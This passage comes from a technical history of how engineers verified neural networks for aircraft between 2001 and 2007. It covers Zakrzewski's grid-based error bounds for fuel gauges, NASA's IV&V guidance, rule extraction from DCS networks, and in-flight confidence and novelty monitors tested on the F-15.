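where wₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden neuron k, and vₖ is the weight from that neuron to the output. For the small neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, K is √0.89, or about 0.94. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every neuron is at its steepest point at once. The patent therefore also explains how to calculate separate constants for each cell of the grid, where most neurons are less steep. It tightens the error bound further by comparing the slopes of the network and the table at the corners of each cell. If both rise at nearly the same rate, the error between them changes slowly, however steep they are.

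The main drawback is the number of test points. At 50 points per input, a network with two inputs needs 50², or 2,500, and one with four inputs needs 50⁴, or 6.25 million. The small networks on the F-15, with three to five inputs each, would have needed between 125,000 and 312.5 million points. A single network with all eight inputs would have needed about 39 trillion. Extra inputs also loosen the bound, because the centre of a cell is farther from its corners. With four inputs and the numbers in the example above, the centre is 0.1 from each corner and the bound rises from 0.045 to 0.07.

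### The fuel gauge

Goodrich wanted these guarantees for its neural fuel gauge, which works from noisy sensor readings. In *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002), the grid covers the physical conditions that produce the readings rather than every combination of readings, since most combinations cannot occur. In the patent's example, these conditions are two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, its temperature and the acceleration. For each grid point, a simulation calculates the sensor readings and the true fuel mass, and the program compares the network's estimate from those readings with the true mass. If the sensor noise has known limits, the Lipschitz constant bounds how much further the noise could shift the estimate.

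Much of the NASA guide's appendix is about whether the training ran properly. Zakrzewski argues that engineers can ignore the training, because the finished network is a fixed mathematical function that they can check directly, as they would a table. This argument is convincing for a network small enough to check on a grid. A condition number may explain why training failed, but engineers don't need that explanation if they have a low error bound over the whole input range. The guide's checks matter more when the grid would be too large, or when the network keeps learning and so there is no finished version to check.

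The later patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004) includes figures for the cost, assuming a computer that can check 20 million points a second:

| Dimensions of the grid | Test points, with 21 per dimension | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.08 million | under a second |
| 10 | 1.67 × 10¹³ | just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.78 × 10²⁶ | over 400 billion years |

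Grids for fuel gauges typically had between one million and ten million points, so the method was practical for them. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the bounds to networks built from polynomials. They also reported that the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on the bounds, a step towards using the method in certification.

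For larger problems, Zakrzewski proposed random testing. If enough random tests all pass, the engineer can be confident that failures are rare, and the number of tests needed does not depend on the number of inputs. Showing that fewer than one input in a million fails, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, takes 13.8 million tests without a failure. Showing that fewer than one in a billion fails, with the same chance of being wrong, takes 13.8 billion.

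This evidence is weaker than a bound because it depends on drawing test inputs with the same frequencies as in service, which engineers may not know. Zakrzewski also compares the result with civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, but that limit applies to each flight hour, not to each calculation. A network that runs 40 times a second, like the one on the F-15, produces 144,000 outputs an hour. If one in a billion were wrong, independently of the others, there would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ wrong outputs per hour.

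In 2022, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues returned to the problem in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, using a fuel gauge adapted from Zakrzewski's. Their network had 12 inputs, from nine pressure sensors and three acceleration measurements, and three hidden layers. Zakrzewski's grid method for gauges had handled only one hidden layer. Sidrane and colleagues described both the network and the sensors as linear constraints and used an optimisation program to search for the largest error, rather than testing points. They still had to divide the problem into 7,488 cells because the fuel height came from a table. The search took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores.

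The worst error was about 15%, and most cells had a worst error between 5% and 10%. Random testing, with 63,000 samples for each fuel level, had suggested much smaller errors. To check whether the optimiser had overestimated the errors, Sidrane and colleagues ran its worst cases through the original sensor model. The resulting errors were nearly as large as the bounds, so the random tests had missed real errors. This is good evidence for calculating bounds even when random testing finds only small errors.

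### Whether the data are right

All of these bounds compare the network with a table or a simulation. Zakrzewski says that if the simulation is inaccurate, the network will be too, and that certifying the network may require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors as well. For example, fuel sloshes when an aircraft manoeuvres, so a network trained on a simulation of still fuel may give the wrong fuel quantity even if it meets its error bound. The patent's method lets engineers widen the noise limits to cover such differences, but they need to know roughly how large the differences are.

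The NASA guide's test data have the same problem. In its sample training table, one derivative is 0.000371 at a sideslip angle of 2 degrees and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. The test table gives 0.00065 at 3.5 degrees, the midpoint between those two values. The other test values follow the same pattern, so they add no information about the aircraft, even though the network was not trained on them.

The 1999 training data described the wrong engine nozzles. Mackall and colleagues do not discuss this mistake, but it is a useful test of the guide.

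| Check | What a pass shows | Would it have found the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test data | The network fits the table between training points | No, if the test data come from the same table |
| Sensitivity | The output has no unexpected jumps | No, since wrong data can be just as smooth |
| Permitted output ranges | The derivatives are plausible | Only if the mistake put one out of range |
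| Error bounds from a grid | The network matches the table everywhere | No |
| Doubling and halving derivatives | The controller tolerates wrong values | No, but it limits the likely harm |
| Comparison with derivatives measured in flight | The data match the aircraft | Yes, if the measurements are accurate enough |

Doubling and halving the derivatives was probably the most valuable ground test. The 2003 flights suggested that one pitching derivative was wrong by more than half, so the engineers had tested errors of about the right size without knowing they had one. This may help explain why the aircraft stayed controllable in 1999 despite its sloppy handling in pitch.

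The guide requires training data that represent the conditions of actual use, and it calls for engineers to look for gaps in the wind-tunnel data. It also calls for them to confirm from telemetry that the network's output is accurate in flight, but it does not specify where to get the correct values for that comparison. On the F-15, those values later came from parameter identification.

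## Guidance funded by NASA's independent verification facility, 2001 to 2007

The 2002 guide left networks that learn in flight to later research. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, paid for part of that research. According to Deadrick's *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems* (2022), NASA established its IV&V programme in 1993 on a recommendation made after the Challenger accident.

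The Facility reviews software that other teams develop. *Mapping Our Progress* (2003), its first annual report, describes independence as technical, managerial and financial, so the reviewers' methods, management and funding come from outside the project. In 2003 the Facility had 37 civil servants and the equivalent of 187 full-time contractors, and its projects included the Space Shuttle, the International Space Station and the X-37 spaceplane. Reviewers analysed the requirements, code and tests for the Swift space telescope and raised more than 500 issues. Before each space station assembly flight, they also judged whether the flight software was ready.

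The Facility defined verification as checking whether the products of each development phase meet the requirements set in the previous one. A network that learns in flight fits this definition poorly, because it keeps changing after the last phase ends.

### The contract with the Institute for Scientific Research

*Need for Peer-Reviewed Research and Development* (February 2001), an entry in NASA's collection of lessons learned, gave neural networks as an example of software for which IV&V needed more research. The Facility then contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, also in Fairmont, to develop methods, with Brian Taylor as principal investigator. According to the 2003 report, NASA funded the work because there was little research on networks that learn in real time, and nobody had a practical way to certify adaptive flight controllers. Work on the F-15 had shown that IV&V techniques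 were reasonably well defined for pretrained networks in constrained environments.

The Institute had written the adaptive network software for the F-15, so its researchers knew the DCS network well and could use the project's requirements documents. But they were developing their methods on their own organisation's network, and the Facility expects its reviewers to be more independent than that. Independence matters less for research than for a review of flight software, though tests by an outside group would have made the results more convincing.

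The original plan was to study how the armed forces train and certify pilots, then apply the same approach to adaptive controllers. However, an examiner can test a pilot on a few emergencies because people who handle those well usually have judgement that carries over to others. A network's success in ten simulated failures is much weaker evidence that it will handle an eleventh. The project's 2007 guidance has a section on simulation but none on pilot certification.

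By the end of 2003 the team had written a prototype program that generated test cases from a single stream of data, and extracted a first set of rules from a DCS network trained on flight data. It had also begun to turn the IEEE's V&V standard, the guidance from Ames and the F-15 project's V&V plan into a list of V&V tasks for neural networks.

### From survey to guidance

The team's survey of research in progress appeared in August 2003. Taylor and colleagues found several experimental methods but no dominant one, and assessed how well each fitted traditional V&V. The usual practice was to test a network on data similar to its training data. They considered this adequate for most systems but insufficient for safety-critical ones, such as aircraft and nuclear reactor controllers.

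The 278-page *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* followed in November 2005. Taylor (2005) describes it as the first step towards a comprehensive guide, since no standard for verifying neural networks existed. One chapter covers risk and hazard analysis. The general frameworks for this analysis were not specific to neural networks and sometimes did not apply to them.

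Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* in April 2007, drawing on more than five years of research and a neural network case study. Martha Wetherholt, NASA's manager for software assurance and safety, endorsed the book, but her endorsement did not require NASA projects to follow it.

### Adding tasks to an ordinary standard

The guide supplements IEEE Std 1012-1998, a general standard for software V&V. The standard divides V&V into processes, activities and tasks, and lists the criteria, inputs and outputs for each task. It also assigns a minimum set of tasks to each software integrity level, much as DO-178B assigns objectives to its levels. An annex links these tasks to ISO/IEC 12207, the international counterpart of the life-cycle standard on which the 2002 guide is based.

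A reviewer who uses the supplement still carries out the standard's ordinary tasks. Pullum and colleagues go through its six processes (management, acquisition, supply, development, operation and maintenance) and recommend what to do differently for a network. They also discuss the main technical topics separately, including hazard analysis, training sets, operational monitors and configuration management, which is the control of versions and changes. The F-15 networks show what such additions involve in practice:

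| Area | Ordinary software | Addition for a network | F-15 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the program must do | What the network must learn, and what it must not | Learn corrections that fit the aircraft, but not from unreliable estimates |
| Configuration management | Versions of code and documents | Versions of training data, design and weights | Which engine nozzles the data describe |
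| Hazard analysis | Faults in code and interfaces | Faults in weights, cells, links and learning | An untrained cell supplies a correction of zero |
| Review of training | None | Coverage of the data, stopping rule and final structure | Some networks have a reduced range |
| Testing | Fixed expected results | Results that depend on earlier learning | The same manoeuvre before and after learning |
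| Operation | Problem reports and updates | Monitors that check the network as it runs | Limits on the derivatives |

Of these, configuration management had the best chance of finding the nozzle mistake before flight. If every training file had a record of the aircraft it described, and that record mentioned the nozzles, a reviewer could have compared "rectangular nozzles" with the actual aircraft. The same practice would have preserved the missing information about which 1999 networks had a reduced range.

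A network that keeps learning creates more versions to control. If a pilot reports odd handling after ten flights, engineers need the network's cells, links and stored corrections from when it happened, as well as the original source code and training data, to reproduce it.

Hazard analysis follows the effects of a fault through the system. For example, if the aircraft enters the region of an untrained DCS cell that still holds zero, the controller goes back to the uncorrected derivative, and the pilot may feel a sudden change in handling. The F-15 team gave such cells a better starting value. Engineers can also make the network ignore cells with too little training, or limit how quickly the derivatives may change. Each of these measures needs its own requirement and test.

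IEEE (2005) revised the standard before the guide came out, so the guide's last chapter covers the changes. The general approach has lasted. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) still takes definitions from IEEE 1012, and IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition.

Pullum argues in a later article, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, that the definitions of verification and validation stay the same when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the AI as a subsystem and check both it and its interfaces, although conventional methods are not enough. Checking the AI separately is harder for networks like the 2006 sigma-pi networks, whose outputs can only be interpreted together with the controller and the moving aircraft.

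### Limiting what a network can learn

A requirement about what a network must not learn has to hold after any sequence of flights, and testers can try only a few. West Virginia University worked on this problem in a research programme that the Facility managed. As NASA describes the project, its researchers considered the whole range of functions that a learning system might compute, given its learning algorithm and data, and called this range the functional envelope. They proposed two methods:

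- **Monotonic learning** requires each new example to preserve or improve on the system's earlier behaviour, so that ground test results remain valid in service.
- **Safe learning** lets the behaviour get better or worse, provided that it always meets a fixed set of safety requirements.

A simplified DCS cell shows how a proof of safe learning could work. Suppose the cell stores a correction c, receives a new value d, and moves a tenth of the way towards it. Its new correction is

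c + 0.1(d − c) = 0.9c + 0.1d,

which always lies between c and d. If the cell starts between −0.005 and 0.005, and the software rejects any new value outside those limits, the stored correction can never leave them. This one line of algebra covers every possible flight history.

The proof does not show that the correction is right. The cell could learn +0.004 when the correct value is −0.004 and still meet the requirement, so engineers must also show that the aircraft is safe with any correction inside the limits. Monotonic learning would be more useful but is harder to achieve with DCS. When a cell moves, the boundary between it and its neighbours also moves, so a flight condition that passed its test may later receive a different cell's correction. The university also studied the stability of learning networks and ways to monitor them in flight.

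### Turning a network into rules

Rule extraction converts the numbers that make up a trained network into if-then statements that a person can read and compare with the requirements. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) adapted a method for radial basis function networks to dynamic cell structure (DCS) networks. Neurons in both types of network respond to inputs near a central point.

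Every cell in a DCS network has a region, made up of all the flight conditions that are closer to that cell than to any other. The method describes each region with one rule:

1. Train the network and record which cell is nearest to each training example.
2. Group the examples that share a nearest cell.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each input in the group.
4. Join these ranges with "and" to form the "if" part.
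5. Use the cell's category as the "then" part, or, if the outputs are continuous, the range of each output.

Darrah and colleagues first tried the method on a standard set of measurements from 150 iris flowers of three species. One resulting rule classified a flower as *Iris virginica* if its sepals were 5.6 to 7.9 cm long and 2.2 to 3.8 cm wide, and its petals were 4.8 to 6.9 cm long and 1.4 to 2.5 cm wide.

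They then trained DCS networks on data from West Virginia University's F-15 simulator, with seven inputs and 26 derivatives divided among five networks. The pitch network used Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip. The paper prints the rules for three of its cells, shown here with rounded values:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If** Mach number | 0.739 to 0.774 | 0.774 to 0.789 | 0.785 to 0.818 |
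| **and** altitude (feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| **and** angle of attack (degrees) | 2.15 to 2.46 | 1.83 to 2.14 | 1.25 to 1.83 |
| **and** sideslip (degrees) | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| **then** pitching moment from angle of attack | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
| **and** pitching moment from canards | −0.003 to 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.008 | 0.008 to 0.017 |
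| **and** pitching moment from stabilators | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **and** pitching moment from pitch rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer can learn something from these rules without knowing how DCS works. For example, the last two derivatives are exactly zero in all three cells. Either zero was the correct value throughout, or the network never received a useful estimate. The engineer cannot tell which from the rules alone, but would know to check those two derivatives.

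### How a reviewer would use the rules

The most direct use of the rules is to compare their ranges with those in the requirements. Darrah and colleagues did this with the F-15 project's software requirements and interface documents. A rule that extends beyond the permitted flight conditions may mean that the network has learned from data it should not have received, or that a simulated failure took the aircraft outside the expected range. Engineers can then run more simulations under those conditions before continuing.

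In another example from the paper, the first two cells start with every value at zero. An F-15 in flight is never at Mach 0, so a rule whose Mach range includes zero should be checked. However, the published procedure takes its ranges from the training examples, not from the cells' positions, so a cell left at zero would extend a rule's range to zero only if a training example also had a value of zero. A cell that attracted no examples would have no rule, so a reviewer should also list the cells without rules, because the network may still use them in flight.

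Rules can also help when a requirement is vague, for example when the derivatives must change smoothly from one region to the next but no one has specified how smoothly. In the table, the ranges for the pitching moment from angle of attack nearly meet or slightly overlap between neighbouring cells, which is encouraging. But each rule gives only a range for its whole region, not the values near the boundary, so the output could still jump from 0.274 to 0.478 between cells 3 and 2. A reviewer who finds a suspicious boundary has to test the network on both sides of it.

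Darrah and colleagues also suggested checking the rules with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations of a requirement. The results apply to the network only if the rules behave the same way it does.

### An example with two cells

The extracted rules often differ from the network because they describe regions as boxes. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, scaled to run from 0 to 10. Cell A is at (2, 2) and cell B is at (6, 8). The network uses A's correction whenever A is nearer, that is, when

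(x − 2)² + (y − 2)² < (x − 6)² + (y − 8)².

This simplifies to

2x + 3y < 23,

so the boundary between the cells is a sloping line.

Now suppose the training examples nearest to A are (1, 1), (1, 6) and (7, 2), and those nearest to B are (5, 5), (6, 9) and (9, 8). The extraction procedure produces two rules:

- If x is between 1 and 7, and y is between 1 and 6, use A.
- If x is between 5 and 9, and y is between 5 and 9, use B.

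These rules cover all six training examples, but other inputs cause trouble:

| Input (x, y) | Cell the network uses | Cell from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | A | A |
| (2, 8) | B | Neither |
| (6, 5.5) | B | Both |
| (4.5, 5.5) | B | A |

The last case, a single wrong rule, is the most dangerous because it looks like a clear answer. When rules are missing or conflict, the reviewer can at least see that there is a problem.

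The F-15 rules also have gaps. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, none of the three rules in the table applies, because cell 1 starts at 20,271 feet and the others start at higher Mach numbers. The network would still find the nearest cell and return a correction.

### Accuracy against readability

Darrah and colleagues divided the data on 150 irises into five groups of 30, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers and disagreed on the other 27 or so.

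This figure measures how closely the rules match the network, not how often either is right. The lecture notes *Understanding the data* call this property fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Fidelity is essential for verification because if the network misclassifies a flower but a rule classifies it correctly, the rule hides the network's error from the reviewer.

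An 82% match is too low for rules to stand in for a flight-critical network. The iris task is also much easier than flight control, with only three possible answers, whereas the F-15 networks produced continuous values. Darrah and colleagues had no agreement figure for the flight data and acknowledged that accuracy was less straightforward to measure for it. They planned to examine how much of the input space the rules covered and how far the rules' boundaries were from the network's.

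The group later developed a geometric method whose rules agreed completely with a trained DCS network. In the two-cell example, one exact rule is "if 2x + 3y is less than 23, use A". Exact rules leave no gaps or overlaps, but they are harder to interpret than a range for each input, especially in larger networks. With 22 cells, as after the early 2003 flight, an exact rule for one cell could need up to 21 comparisons, each combining several inputs such as Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. Darrah and colleagues had warned in 2004 that an exact description might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

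A single set of rules may therefore not be both readable and an exact match for the network. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by using readable rules and exact rules for different purposes. Simple ranges help people find odd regions and missing data, while a computer can check exact rules that are hard to read. A reviewer should not approve a network just because the simple rules look sensible.

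For a network that learns in flight, even exact rules soon become outdated. Suppose new data moves cell B in the example from (6, 8) to (8, 8), while A stays where it is. The boundary becomes x + y = 10, and an input of (4, 5.5) switches from B to A. Engineers can extract new rules after each flight to see what has changed, but preventing a bad correction during the flight requires a monitor on the aircraft.

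Darrah continued to work on DCS rules and later supervised a dissertation on inserting rules into a network. In *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, Elsarrar (2019) converted rules that an expert could write and check into a starting network, trained it, and extracted the rules again. Starting with expert rules could make the network more accurate, and comparing the rules before and after training shows a reviewer what changed. But because training can alter the inserted rules, they cannot replace a requirement about what the network must never learn.

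## Estimating in flight whether to trust the network, 2002 to 2007

Ground tests cover the weights a network has at the time, but a network that learns in flight will later use other weights, and nobody knows their values until something on the aircraft changes. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, add that learning can settle on different answers from different starting points. An adaptive controller may have to restart in flight, after a computer reboot or when the pilot switches it on, so engineers can't count on it starting from the conditions they tested. A damaged aircraft may need useful learning within a few seconds, but engineers couldn't prove that learning would finish within a given time without making assumptions about the controller's starting conditions and the aircraft.

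Two groups therefore wrote programs to run alongside the network. At Ames, Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann, a co-author of the 2002 guide, estimated how uncertain the network's output was. At West Virginia University, Yan Liu, Bojan Cukic and others checked whether the incoming data looked like normal flight and how well the network had learned from that data. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) describes continual monitoring as the most promising way to validate adaptive systems, because nobody can list every condition these systems will meet.

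### An error bar from uncertain weights

The Confidence Tool, a NASA Ames program, puts an error bar around each network output. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (Gupta and Schumann, 2004) defines the error bar as the range that contains the true value with 95% probability. The method is Bayesian, so it treats the network's weights as uncertain and describes them with a probability distribution.

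1. Assume that each training target d is the network's output y plus random noise with variance σ², and that large weights are less likely than small ones. The best weights are then those that minimise

   S(w) = (1/2σ²) Σₙ (dₙ − y(xₙ, w))² + (α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ².

The first term is the training error. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. The probability of any set of weights, given the data, is proportional to e^(−S).

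2. Near the best weights, S is shaped roughly like a bowl. If Δw is the distance from the bottom, S rises by ½ ΔwᵀAΔw, where A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of S. The weights therefore have approximately a normal distribution with covariance A⁻¹. A steep bowl means that the data leave little doubt about the weights.

3. A small change in the weights changes the output by gᵀΔw, where g is the gradient, a list of the output's sensitivities to each weight. Uncertainty in the weights therefore gives the output a variance of gᵀA⁻¹g.

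4. The noise adds its own variance, so

   output variance = σ² + gᵀA⁻¹g.

The 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the output.

Suppose a network has one weight and computes y = wx. The noise variance is 0.01, α is 1, and there are ten training examples, five with an input of 0.5 and five with −0.5. Then A = (10 × 0.25)/0.01 + 1 = 251. The gradient is x, so the output variance is 0.01 + x²/251.

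| Input | Variance from noise | Variance from the weight | Standard deviation | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.105 | ±0.21 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.214 | ±0.42 |

At an input of 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty comes from noise. An input of 3 is far outside the training data, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the prediction. With 100 examples instead of ten, A would be 2,501 and the standard deviation at 3 would fall to 0.117. More data could not reduce the standard deviation below 0.1, which is that of the noise.

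### Calculating the error bar while the network learns

For a pretrained network, engineers can calculate A once, and the error bar then depends only on the input. In flight, the weights and the training data keep changing, so the online version of the tool, CT/OLNN, recalculates the error bars from the history of training data and the network's current parameters. Gupta and Schumann built it in the simulation program Simulink, on top of a model of the F-15 controller. It handled sigma-pi networks, like those in the Generation 2 design, and networks with a single hidden layer.

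Sigma-pi networks suit the method well because their output is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore the list of those products, and the approximation in step 3 is exact.

Deciding how much history to use is harder. In the one-weight example, each new measurement at an input of 0.5 adds 25 to A. At 80 measurements a second, A would exceed 120,000 after a minute, and the error bar would reflect almost nothing but noise. If the aircraft then lost a control surface, the formula would still give a narrow error bar, because nearly all the data would describe the undamaged aircraft. An online tool therefore has to discount old data or widen the bar in some other way when conditions change.

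Jacklin and colleagues report that the Confidence Tool has only two settings, which engineers calculate from preliminary information about process noise and measurement noise. In estimation generally, process noise describes how much the true values may drift between measurements. A higher process noise setting makes an estimator give less weight to past data, so it detects a failure sooner but is less certain in steady flight.

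### Simulated failures on the F-15

Gupta and Schumann tested the tool in three simulated flights, each with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. In the first, nothing failed. The network made a small correction for inaccuracies in the aircraft model, and the error bar widened while the network adapted, then narrowed again. In the other two, a control surface also stuck at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle in each flight. The network's output had to be much larger, and the error bar was much wider. One of these failures left the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the output oscillated widely with very low confidence.

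Gupta, Guenther and colleagues used Dryden's real-time F-15 simulator, which has a cockpit. A canard failed while the simulated aircraft was flying at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. Around the same time, the pilot began a series of doublets, quick stick movements one way and then the other. The error bar was narrow before the failure and widened substantially after it. Later doublets still made the network adapt, but the bar was much narrower by then. Gupta and colleagues took this as a clear sign that the network was learning to compensate for the failure.

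The doublets made the failure apparent in the aircraft's motion. In smooth, level flight, a failed surface may cause little tracking error, so the network has little to learn from and the tool's confidence estimate may barely fall. A narrow error bar before a manoeuvre is therefore weak evidence of how the network will perform during it.

The slides *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) list the tool as tested on Dryden's IFCS F-15. In a plot for a 2-degree failure of the left stabilator, the pitch confidence measure is high where the controller's errors are small. Comparing confidence with these errors is a sensible check because how well the aircraft follows its commands can be measured in flight, when the correct weights are unknown. The slides don't give the number of runs or a limit for acceptable confidence, and they don't make clear whether the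 tool ran aboard the aircraft or in its simulator.

All of these results are encouraging. But to show that a 95% error bar contains the correct value 95% of the time, engineers would need to count how often it did so over many runs, including runs with failures. Neither Gupta and Schumann nor Gupta and colleagues published such a count.

### From the network's error to the aircraft's handling

A pilot could not judge whether to land immediately from a standard deviation of 0.2 in the pitch network's output, so Gupta and colleagues described a companion program, the envelope tool, which also uses Bayesian methods. They intended the two tools together to assess the aircraft's performance in real time and estimate its handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly it. An extended abstract by the same group, *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers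 for Aerospace Applications*, describes an interface that passes this information to the flight's planner, which was the pilot on the F-15 but could be software on an uncrewed aircraft.

Handling is difficult to calculate because the usual measure is a pilot's opinion on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means loss of control. Gupta and colleagues instead fitted the aircraft's complicated pitch response with a low-order equivalent system, a simple equation whose few parameters include damping, natural frequency and time delay. Military specifications give acceptable values for these.

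| Aircraft | Damping ratio | Natural frequency (radians per second) | Time delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.005 |
| Damaged, after the network had adapted | 0.63 | 2.02 | 0.026 |

The damaged aircraft responded more slowly, but the delay stayed too small to make oscillations likely. The simple equation fitted the damaged aircraft less well than the undamaged one, so this way of estimating handling is less reliable after a failure, when the pilot most needs it.

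The group also simulated canard failures by multiplying the canards' normal movement by factors from −0.5 to 2, with negative factors moving them the wrong way. The network noticeably reduced the sudden pitching that followed negative factors but made almost no difference at the positive end of the range. After the initial disturbance, the aircraft responded to the pilot the same way with the network on or off. These were engineering analyses of simulated flights, and Gupta and colleagues reported no separate test of the envelope tool's estimates during a flight.

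### Using the error bar to stop learning

Jacklin and colleagues proposed using the Confidence Tool's output to signal when to stop and start learning. This could help with a problem that arises when learning works well. Once the controller has good parameters, the aircraft follows commands closely and the control signals barely change, so sensor noise makes up most of the variation in the data. An algorithm that estimates how the aircraft responds to its controls may then start fitting the noise and, if left running, can drive its estimates towards zero. The known remedies were to switch learning off at certain times or to add small deliberate movements to the controls, but Jacklin and colleagues considered both difficult to verify analytically.

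A confidence signal gives engineers a more principled rule for when to switch. They could let the network learn while the error bar is wide and freeze its weights once the bar stays narrow. If the bar stays wide for too long, the aircraft could disengage the network and return to a conventional controller. These rules still need limits, which the F-15 tests did not provide.

Jacklin and colleagues also suggested that a modified version of the tool could guarantee the network's maximum error for certification. That would need a substantial change, because even if the assumptions are exactly right, a 95% error bar excludes the true value one time in 20, or about 14,400 times an hour for a network that produces 80 outputs a second.

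### Recognising data outside normal flight

The West Virginia group worked mainly on the DCS network. Because DCS can reproduce a bad estimate long after learning it, it makes sense to check data before the network learns from them. Researchers on the F-15 project had already recognised this. According to Tech Briefs, a secondary goal of the flight demonstration of parameter identification was to assess the results automatically, in order to choose which data a learning network should use.

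Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues (2004), in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, used support vector data description. The method learns only from normal flight data, because nobody can supply examples of every possible failure. It finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data and treats anything outside it as novel.

Real flight data rarely fill a neat sphere, so the method measures similarity with the function K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/s²). This is 1 for identical points and approaches zero as they move apart, at a rate set by s. The squared distance of a new point z from the sphere's centre is

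D² = 1 − 2 Σᵢ aᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the xᵢ are the normal points and the coefficients aᵢ add up to 1. Most of the coefficients are zero, so only a few points define the boundary. The detector accepts z if D² is no greater than the square of the sphere's radius.

Suppose there are only two normal readings, 0 and 1, and s = 1. By symmetry, each has a coefficient of ½, and the squared radius is 0.316.

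| New reading | D² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.126 | Normal |
| 1.2 | 0.486 | Novel |
| 3 | 1.666 | Novel |
| 30 | 1.684 | Novel |

The last two rows show a limitation. D² can't rise above 1.684 here, so it barely distinguishes a large departure from an enormous one.

For the F-15, Liu and colleagues trained the detector to recognize normal flight on 800 data points from one 40-second simulated flight, recorded 20 times a second. Each point combined four sensor readings, including Mach number, altitude and angle of attack, with three errors in the derivatives. They tested the detector on two ten-second flights, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees, and in the second, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron.

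The detector gave each point a novelty score based on its distance from the boundary. In both flights the highest scores came after the failure, and they were higher for the missing aileron, the more serious damage. Data from the stuck stabilator lay closer to the boundary, so a loose threshold would be more likely to miss it. Liu and colleagues called the detection reasonably accurate but gave no count of missed points or false alarms.

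The test covered only two failures, and the 40 seconds of flight are a very small sample of normal conditions. A healthy aircraft that climbed to an altitude missing from that sample could look as novel as a damaged one. A larger sample would help, but the basic method slows as data accumulate because its computation time grows with the cube of the number of points, n. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced this growth to n^(3/2) log n by dividing the data into parts and combining the results. For 800 points, that cuts the calculation by a factor of roughly 2,000, ignoring constant factors, and Liu reported that the detector could then run in real time.

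### Temporary disturbances and real failures

A detector that blocked all novel data would defeat the purpose of the controller, because a damaged aircraft produces novel data that the network has to learn from. In a 2006 paper, Liu, Cukic and colleagues therefore considered how large the novelty is and how long it lasts. A brief disturbance, such as sensor noise, should not reach the network, but the network should learn from a persistent change, which probably means that the aircraft itself has changed.

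If the detector scores 20 points a second and waits for ten novel points in a row, the network starts learning half a second late. Liu, Cukic and colleagues recognised that the system must respond to extreme changes as quickly as possible, even though it may become clear only later whether a change is temporary. In their tests on the simulated F-15, the detector filtered out temporary disturbances and detected the failures. But a sensor that fails permanently also produces a long run of novel points, and the network should not learn from them. Telling a broken sensor from a broken aileron requires other information, such as a second sensor.

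### The validity index

The novelty detector checks the network's inputs, while the validity index, developed by the West Virginia group, measures confidence in each DCS output. The program collects statistics as the network adapts and uses them to estimate how well the network has learned each region of flight conditions. Schumann and Liu (2006), in *Advances in Neural Networks*, presented the validity index for DCS and the Ames Bayesian confidence measure for sigma-pi networks.

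The ordinary confidence interval for an average shows why such statistics are useful. Suppose the corrections reaching each of two DCS cells vary with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the first cell averages four corrections and the second averages 100, their standard errors are 0.0005 and 0.0001. The second cell's average therefore deserves more trust, even if both cells store the same correction.

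In the F-15 experiments, Liu found that the index identified poor fits where data were sparse or learning was inadequate. This would have been useful for the 2003 network, where copying the first valid correction into every cell had made untrained cells look trained. A record of how much data each cell had received would show which cells had been trained.

The index was meant for a version of DCS that collected data in a buffer before learning from them. When the network learned from each data point as it arrived, the group instead used monitors based on Lyapunov functions, which react quickly to changes inside the network.

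### When the monitor is wrong

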